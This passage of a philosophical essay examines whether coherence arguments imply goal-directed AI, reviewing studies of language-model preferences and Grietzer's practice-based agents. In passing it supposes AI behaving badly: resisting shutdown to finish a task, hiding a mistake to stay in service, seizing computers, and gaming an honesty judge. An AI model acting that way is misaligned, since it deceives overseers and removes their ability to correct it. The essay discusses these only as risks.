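Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objects to a later step. Even if capable agents do maximise expected utility, he argues, nothing follows about how they will behave. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reconstructs his argument in three lines:

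1. Any behaviour whatsoever maximises some utility function.
2. Not all behaviour is goal-directed.
3. So the fact that a system's behaviour maximises some utility function doesn't imply that it is goal-directed.

Any behaviour maximises some utility function, even that of a robot that lies on the floor and twitches. A utility function over whole histories of the world can assign 1 to histories in which the robot makes exactly the twitches it actually makes in each situation, and 0 to all others. The robot maximises this function by twitching as it does, but it isn't pursuing anything in the ordinary sense, and it won't try to seize the power supply.

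The same argument applies to the taxi passenger, whose favourite history may be the one in which he visits Berkeley and San Jose, spends three dollars and comes home. Most tourists have preferences like this. The argument takes Maurice's device to its limit by treating each whole history as a separate option, so the axioms forbid nothing.

We could restrict what a utility function can depend on. If the passenger cares only about where he ends up and how much money he has, and prefers more money to less, no utility function fits his three rides. But this restriction is too strict for many sensible agents. Two games of chess can end with the same pieces on the same squares even if a player cheated in only one of them, and someone who loves chess cares about the difference. To choose a better restriction, we have to know which features of a history the agent cares about, and we can't learn that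 from the theorem.

In practice, the people who train an agent may supply the restriction. If a company rewards an agent for finishing tasks and penalises wasted steps, an agent that likes going in circles will score badly, and training will tend to change it. It is therefore reasonable to expect many artificial agents to care about results, but this conclusion depends on a premise about what companies reward, in addition to the four axioms.

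### Pressure towards coherence

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) accepts that a coherent agent could in principle behave in any way, but argues that knowing an agent is coherent still helps us predict what it will do. Evidence about an agent almost never rules out any behaviour completely, but it can still make some behaviour much more likely.

Grace also points out that an agent's coherence depends on the preferences it really has, not on whether an onlooker can think up a utility function for it. She describes an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades it to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a dollar off for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for a membership with no mornings. An onlooker could make these choices coherent by supposing that the program enjoys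 talking to the gym's sales program. But if it wants the user to have both a good membership and money, and weighs these differently from one choice to the next, it is wasting a dollar a week by its own standards and has some reason to change.

To show that such inner facts can be real, she imagines two couples in parked cars. One couple is happy sitting there. The other couple is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Both cars are standing still, but we should expect only the second couple to drive off once they settle their argument.

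Grace argues that incoherence can disappear because the agent reforms itself, its makers select or redesign it, or more coherent rivals outcompete it. She expects a reformed agent to resemble the old one. If it treated a red ball as worth anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones, it will probably settle on about twelve, and it is unlikely to develop an unrelated passion, such as riding dolphins. It will waste less and pursue its goals more forcefully, much as a company achieves more when it stops changing chief executives and reversing their policies.

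This seems right about agents with cyclic or wavering preferences, and it means that reform is unlikely to produce Shah's twitching robot. The strength of the force is harder to measure. Grace notes that humans still make the inconsistent choices about the million dollars after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* adds that the force acts only on creatures whose choices can thwart their preferences, and some artificial systems may have no such preferences.

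Training is the most obvious source of pressure on current systems to be coherent. *Agency and Coherence*, a short forum post, quotes Yudkowsky's example of an agent that trades five apples for something on Monday, trades that for two oranges on Tuesday, and then trades the oranges for four apples. In his example, an "outer optimizer" trains the agent out of this behavior. The post adds that incoherence hurts agents more when they are surrounded by coherent rivals, because the rivals look for chances to exploit them. Most machine-learning models train alone, so the pressure on them is weaker, though it may add up over a long training run.

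A comment on the post shows that coherence can also put an agent at a disadvantage if it takes too much time. Suppose one agent never slips and takes one unit of time per step, while another takes 0.99 units but slips on 1 per cent of its steps. On a task of n steps, the faster agent has a probability of 0.99ⁿ of making no slips and so finishing first. This probability is above a half for tasks of up to 68 steps. Selection would therefore favour the faster agent on short tasks and the careful one on long tasks. Whether today's models become more coherent as they improve is an empirical question.

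Even strong pressure of this kind needn't produce a utility function. Training that penalises waste gives an agent a reason to stop paying for taxis in a circle, but no reason to close the gaps in its preferences if it already follows Thornley's policy, because the gaps then don't lead to waste. So Grace can be right that capable agents will tend to become less wasteful and more purposeful, even if Thornley is right that they need not maximise expected utility. An agent may still be dangerous with goals much less exact than a utility function. An agent that wants to finish its task could have a reason to stop us switching it off without having any view on how an egg compares with an album.

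### Which preferences the axioms apply to

Yudkowsky's argument applies only once an agent has stated which things it prefers. It shows that the agent can either trade those things off consistently or lose some of them, but it doesn't establish what the agent should prefer. Grace makes a similar concession about an agent that values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and at ten on every other day. This agent is coherent, so it feels no pressure to change. Its makers may want to change it if they value red balls the same all week and dislike giving up extra blue balls on Tuesdays, but that pressure comes from their own preferences.

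The axioms also don't determine how to fix conflicting preferences. The taxi passenger can break his cycle by reversing any one of his three preferences, and his favourite city will be San Francisco, Berkeley or San Jose depending on which one he reverses. Grace wonders whether an incoherent creature must, by its own standards, want to reform, since it favoured every trade that led to its loss. She sets the question aside and assumes that such creatures usually do want to.

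We also have to decide which preferences an agent has before we can test them, which raises Davidson's problem again. If we interpret an artificial agent charitably, we will tend to find coherent preferences, so we can't count their coherence as a discovery about the agent. Grace hopes to avoid this by looking at the agent's internal mechanisms. But she admits it isn't clear when an inner state counts as a preference, and suggests that it depends on something like whether the state favours certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. To apply that test, we still have to say which outcomes are the same.

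A warehouse robot drives from one shelf to a second, then to a third and back to the first, using 3 per cent of its battery. If it makes each move because it prefers the next shelf to the one it is at, it has been money-pumped, since it has used battery only to return to where it started. But if it is patrolling for leaks, it has done its job. The patrol reading satisfies the axioms, and a charitable interpreter will prefer it, but she would prefer it even if the robot were broken. To find out which reading is right, she could fix the sprinklers so that there were no leaks to check for, or let the battery run low and see whether the robot stopped to recharge. She would need to know what patrols are for to interpret the robot's response.

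## Whether language models have coherent preferences, and what that would show

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from vast amounts of text to predict the next word. They are easier to question than a warehouse robot because researchers can ask them which of two things they prefer. Their answers often fit a utility function well. The list view and the interlinking view differ on what such a fit shows.

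### A kayak or a carbon tax

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) drew up 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world they would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They usually asked each question ten times and swapped the order of the options because some models favour one letter.

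They then gave each outcome a mean utility and a variance. They assumed that a model comparing two outcomes draws a utility for each at random and picks the outcome with the higher one. If one outcome has a mean of 1 and the other 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should pick the first 84 per cent of the time. The fit is good if utilities estimated from some of a model's choices predict the rest.

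The fit improved as models became more capable. In the largest models, preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle less than 1 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for a model choosing at random between each pair. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option a little over 60 per cent of the time.

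The evidence is better for transitivity than for completeness. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisive answers as a sign of completeness, but a model that must answer "A" or "B" can't decline to compare. Offered a car or $3,000, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option came first. It always took the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. The researchers conclude that the model expresses indifference by always answering "A", and they found that counting such answers as ties improved the fit.

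But GPT-4o may instead have had one of Thornley's preferential gaps. To find out, we could raise the $3,000 to $3,100 and see whether it then chose the money. The fitted utilities can't settle this, because they can fit incomplete preferences well if the car's utility has a very wide spread. Suppose the utility of $3,000 averages 0 and that of $3,100 averages 0.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, while the car's averages 0 with a standard deviation of 10. A model with these utilities would almost always choose $3,100 over $3,000, but would choose the car over either sum only about half the time.

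A more familiar worry is that a model's preferences depend on how the questions are worded. The researchers translated the questions into six other languages, rephrased them, introduced typing errors, relabelled the options and placed the questions inside long software logs. The fitted utilities of GPT-4o and a smaller version of it stayed highly correlated across these changes. This is reassuring about those two models, but utilities can correlate well overall even when a model's choices between closely ranked outcomes change.

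### Cycles that noise does not explain

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, searched more thoroughly for cycles. They asked seven models which of two jokes was funnier, whom a runaway car should hit, which city had more people and which isotope had the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and the models compared every pair using four wordings of the question, in both orders and with random labels.

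Their test uses a rule about frequencies. If a model picks A over B 60 per cent of the time and B over C 70 per cent of the time, it should pick A over C at least 70 per cent of the time. Choices based on a single ranking with equal random noise obey this rule. The models broke it by more than such noise could explain in nearly every combination of model and task, even when the researchers compared only answers to the same wording in the same order. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

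Breaking the rule is a less serious problem for *Utility Engineering* than it might seem, because Mazeika's method lets the noise differ from one outcome to another, so the utilities it assigns can themselves break the rule. The utilities for the car and the two sums of money do. The model would almost always pick $3,100 over $3,000 and would pick $3,000 over the car half the time, so under the rule it should almost always pick $3,100 over the car, but it would do so only about 52 per cent of the time. A cycle like the one with the athlete is a more serious problem, because no single set of average utilities can produce it, however the noise varies.

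Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model's answers combine several consistent rankings, as the votes of a parliament do. Assuming several rankings often predicted new choices better than assuming one noisy ranking. However, one ranking was enough for Gemma 4 31B on three of the four tasks, though it needed about three for jokes. DeepSeek-R1 14B needed about four rankings for half-lives, even though these have a right answer that doesn't depend on values. Some of the cycles about jokes may also come from unsettled guesses rather than competing tastes.

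The results of two other studies depend on which norm they test. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models choosing between investment portfolios largely satisfied tests of completeness, transitivity and continuity. But adding another portfolio changed how they chose between the original ones, much as the medium house changed what Davidson's tenant chose. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models to judge what a person would pay for things. If she would pay $50 for a jacket and $30 for a hat, she should pay $20 to swap the hat for the jacket. No single utility function could faithfully summarise the models' answers. However, this inconsistency is in the models' judgements about her preferences, not in their own preferences.

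*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) uses "incoherence" in another sense, for the share of a model's error that comes from variance between runs rather than from bias, which is the same in every run. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 7 has a squared error of 9, all of it from bias, so its incoherence is zero. If a model answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half, it has the same squared error, but all of it comes from variance, so its incoherence is 100 per cent. A model that always judged Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller would also score zero, though it would break a rule of probability every time. The measure is useful for predicting accidents, but it doesn't show whether a model satisfies the norms on the list.

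### Must a next-word predictor be exploitable?

Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, a paper from 2024, argued that cycles are built into language models. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A language model gives each possible answer a probability, then outputs the likeliest answer or draws one at random.
2. If these probabilities respect what the answers mean, they reflect how likely the model takes various complete rankings of the options to be.
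3. The model spreads its probability over several rankings, because the text it learned from supports several.
4. So its choices will form cycles, and someone can charge it for going round them.

Suppose the model's probabilities for rankings of A, B and C are these:

| Ranking, best first | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40% |
| B, C, A | 20% |
| C, A, B | 20% |
| C, B, A | 20% |

The rankings that put A above B have a total probability of 60 per cent, as do those that put B above C and those that put C above A. A model that always gives its most likely answer will therefore choose A over B, B over C and C over A, and will pay a little for each swap. Yet every ranking in the table is consistent, as in the parliament that Chawla and colleagues describe.

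Goldstein assumes that each question comes in a fresh conversation. A model with its earlier answers in context can keep its later ones consistent with them, so Goldstein suggests that the agent, if there is one, may belong to a single conversation rather than to the underlying model. The same ability limits the paper's proposal to defend humanity against a hostile AI by offering it losing trades, since an AI that kept a record of its trades could learn to refuse.

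Developers now train models further with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs for their quality or results. Goldstein considers this training irrelevant, because the model still gives probabilities to words and draws its output from them. But the third premise depends on where those probabilities come from. A model that imitates many writers has to reflect their disagreements, whereas a model rewarded for certain choices can put nearly all its probability on one ranking. If one ranking has more than half the probability, it decides every pair, so a model that gives its most likely answer can't produce a cycle.

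A model that draws its answers at random can still produce a cycle, but much less often. With the probabilities in the table, it would do so 28 per cent of the time. If it gave a probability of 99 per cent to one ranking and 1 per cent to the reverse, it would do so about 1 per cent of the time. The guarantee therefore no longer holds after reinforcement learning, although cycles may still occur. GPT-OSS 20B, which OpenAI trained partly with reinforcement learning, still produced the cycle about the athlete.

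Goldstein also doubts that language models could have beliefs and desires, because we can explain their outputs better by the probabilities of words. But that isn't enough to rule them out. We could in principle explain Ruth's walk to the shop by her nerve cells, and that wouldn't mean she didn't want sealant. For Davidson, the question is whether we can also make sense of what she does, and a low-level explanation doesn't settle that.

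### What the preferences are for

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a model's preferences affect its work. They fitted utilities to the choices of seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. Some of the options were policies, and others were saving the lives of various animals or of people from various religions and countries. On average, the utilities correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting.

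The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that the sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For each comparison, a model wrote one entry for an outcome it had ranked high and another for an outcome it had ranked low. Three other language models, which saw neither promise, judged which entry was better. The researchers also tried other changes to the prompt:

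| Change to the prompt | How often the judges preferred the result |
|---|---|
| Promising a high-ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| Urging the model to do its best | 76.8% |
| Calling it "world-class" instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Promising to fund something harmful, compared with promising nothing | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance. The second shows that the models could write better and that the judges could tell the difference, so we can't attribute the first to the tasks or the judges.

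If being an agent consists in satisfying enough of the norms, as the agency claim says, then the 94.4 per cent is evidence that these models are agents. But the choices test only transitivity, and the format forces something that looks like completeness. They don't test means-end coherence, enkrasia or persistence. A three-line program that always picked the option with fewer letters would fit a utility function perfectly, though nobody would call it an agent. Interpreting a model charitably also tends to make it look coherent, though checking the utilities against fresh choices partly guards against this.

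A defender of the list could reasonably require something to satisfy more norms before calling it an agent, but that doesn't help much with the writing competition. If a model intended to bring about its favourite outcome and believed that this required a better essay, writing an ordinary one would look like means-end incoherence. The simpler explanation is that the model doesn't intend to bring about the outcome, just as people prefer many things without trying to get them. The models may therefore have broken no norm on the list, and the list gives us no reason to find the result odd.

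Someone who holds the interlinking view would ask how the preferences connect to anything the model does. It is hard to say what a language model would do with a kayak, or even what would count as its having one, and the same questions came up about the man with the saucer of mud. A model can usually give a fluent answer when asked why it wants the kayak, but we would also need to find that the answer fits what the model does when it isn't answering questions about kayaks.

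There is some evidence of such connections. In 20 simple scenarios, Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models valued an early stage according to how likely it was to lead to a good ending. The pattern disappeared when the chances were unrealistic, for example when hard work made a promotion less likely. This looks like valuing something as a means, but it only connects one answer with another, and the model isn't working towards a promotion. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences did predict their advice about donations and what they refused to do, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

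The competition is weaker evidence against the models than it first seems. A good translator does her job well even if she dislikes what her client will do with the money. If the models were behaving like her, their equal effort across the other causes made sense as part of translating, and on the interlinking view it should count in their favour. The models did worse work for the harmful causes, which complicates this explanation. But the researchers chose harmful causes that training had probably taught the models to avoid, so the drop may be a reaction to a few alarming words.

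Preferences about time raise a further difficulty. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o values delayed money along a hyperbolic curve, as people tend to. On one such curve, a dollar in n months is worth 1/(1 + 0.1n) dollars now. At that rate, $1,150 in two months is worth about $958, which is less than $1,000 now. But $1,150 in fourteen months is worth about $479, which is more than the $455 or so that $1,000 in twelve months is worth. Somebody with these preferences chooses to wait for the $1,150 and then, a year later, wishes she had chosen the $1,000. This is a real conflict for a person because she lives through the year, whereas a model that answers the two questions in separate conversations never reaches the point where it would regret its choice.

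A better test of the interlinking view would give a model something to be occupied with. Suppose a model says it prefers well-documented software, and we set it to work on a large program for several days. We could see whether it writes documentation when nobody asks, leaves some out when a deadline is close, and adds the missing parts later. A utility function might describe this behavior afterwards, but we would understand why the model took each action by seeing how the action fit into the work, as we do with Ruth and the boat.

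### Promoting honesty honestly

Peli Grietzer's 2026 essay *After Orthogonality*, in The Gradient, proposes building artificial agents that act from practices instead of goals. Its slogan is "promote x x-ingly". For example, a mathematician who wants mathematics to flourish tries to help it do so by doing good mathematics, and doesn't bribe journals even if bribery would help her field.

For this to work, doing x well now must usually lead to more of x later. Grietzer takes the example of mathematics from Terence Tao, who observes that good mathematics tends to lead to more good mathematics. But how good a piece of mathematics is only roughly matches how much it helps later mathematics. If a billionaire promised $100 billion to mathematical research on condition that a famous mathematician did some long division by hand, the long division would be the most useful mathematics anyone could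 do that day, but it wouldn't be excellent mathematics.

Grietzer extends the idea to virtues such as honesty and kindness, which apply to whatever an agent is doing, and offers a rule for choosing between actions. For honesty, the agent adds two scores. The first depends on how honest the action is and has an upper limit. The second depends on how much honesty the agent can expect from itself in future and has a lower limit.

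Suppose an AI assistant finds a serious mistake in a report it wrote. We score the honesty of each action out of 10, and give the assistant one extra point for every 10 units of honesty it expects from itself later, up to 3 extra points.

| Action | Honesty now | Honesty expected later | Total under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the mistake in full today | 9 | 10 units, so 1 point | 10 |
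| Admit it briefly today and build a log that exposes future mistakes | 8 | 25 units, so 2.5 points | 10.5 |
| Hide it, to stay in service and be honest for years | 1 | 1,000 units, so 3 points | 4 |

The assistant builds the log, accepting slightly less honesty today for much more later. An agent that simply added up present and future honesty would hide the mistake. In this case, the lower limit prevents the assistant from giving up more than 3 points of honesty now for the sake of the future, but nothing in the rule justifies choosing 3.

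Grietzer concedes that we can still describe agents that follow such a rule as maximising expected utility, which is unsurprising if, as Shah argues, any behaviour maximises something. They differ from the agents Grietzer calls consequentialist in which utility function they have. If two histories of the world are exactly alike except that the assistant lied in one, a consequentialist agent values them almost equally, because it cares about results. Grietzer's agent doesn't, because the lie itself matters to it.

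The essay begins by claiming that rational people don't have goals. This concession makes that claim less dramatic and helps us compare the two views. The assistant can satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, but so could an agent that hid the mistake. The assistant's good sense comes from the scores for honesty, and to assign those we have to understand what honesty requires when someone finds a mistake in a report.

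Joel Leibo and colleagues also start from what suits a situation instead of from goals. In their theory of appropriateness, much of human thought and social behaviour is pattern completion. People learn from their culture what to expect of someone like them in a given situation, and act accordingly. The theory applies easily to language models, which learn to complete patterns in text, and it suggests that a model may reasonably answer differently in different settings. But it doesn't justify all the cycles Chawla and colleagues found, because cycles persisted when the wording and order stayed the same.

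The two accounts differ when a community is wrong. Grietzer thinks that people can improve the standards of a practice by taking part in it, so a mathematician can be right to pursue work that her colleagues think is pointless. Huck Finn's town expected a boy like him to turn Jim in. A theory of appropriateness can explain why Huck felt guilty but not, by itself, why he was right to disobey. This matters if we want a standard for how a rational agent should behave, but it is no objection to a theory that only describes how people do behave.

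Grietzer's own account leaves it unclear where a practice ends. A mathematician may be doing mathematics when she picks up a pen, but it is less clear whether she is when she takes the bus to her office or buys amphetamines to stay awake. An artificial mathematician may be doing mathematics when it runs a calculation, and we would like to say that it isn't when it seizes the world's computers to run a bigger one. Grietzer calls such questions complex and doesn't claim to have a general answer, but proposes surrounding each practice with others that support it, such as raising money or maintaining buildings, and requiring the agent to do everything carefully, kindly and honestly. This rules out seizing the computers, but it relies on the virtues to do so, when the boundaries of mathematics were supposed to rule it out. Kindness has unclear boundaries too, since it can be hard to know whether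 it is kind to tell a friend that his novel is bad.

It is also unknown whether training could produce agents like this. Grietzer lists conditions that reinforcement learning would have to meet. Rewarding honest actions would have to make a model honest in new situations, and honest actions would have to bring in enough of what the model needs to keep acting honestly. The model would also have to be able to become more capable without becoming less honest, as an engineering manager can get better at the job without becoming ruthless. Finally, the trained model would have to help build a better judge of honesty for the next round. Grietzer argues that these conditions are plausible but reports no experiment that tests them. The first may be the hardest to meet, because a judge can reward only what looks honest to it, and a model might learn to pass the judge's checks without being honest.
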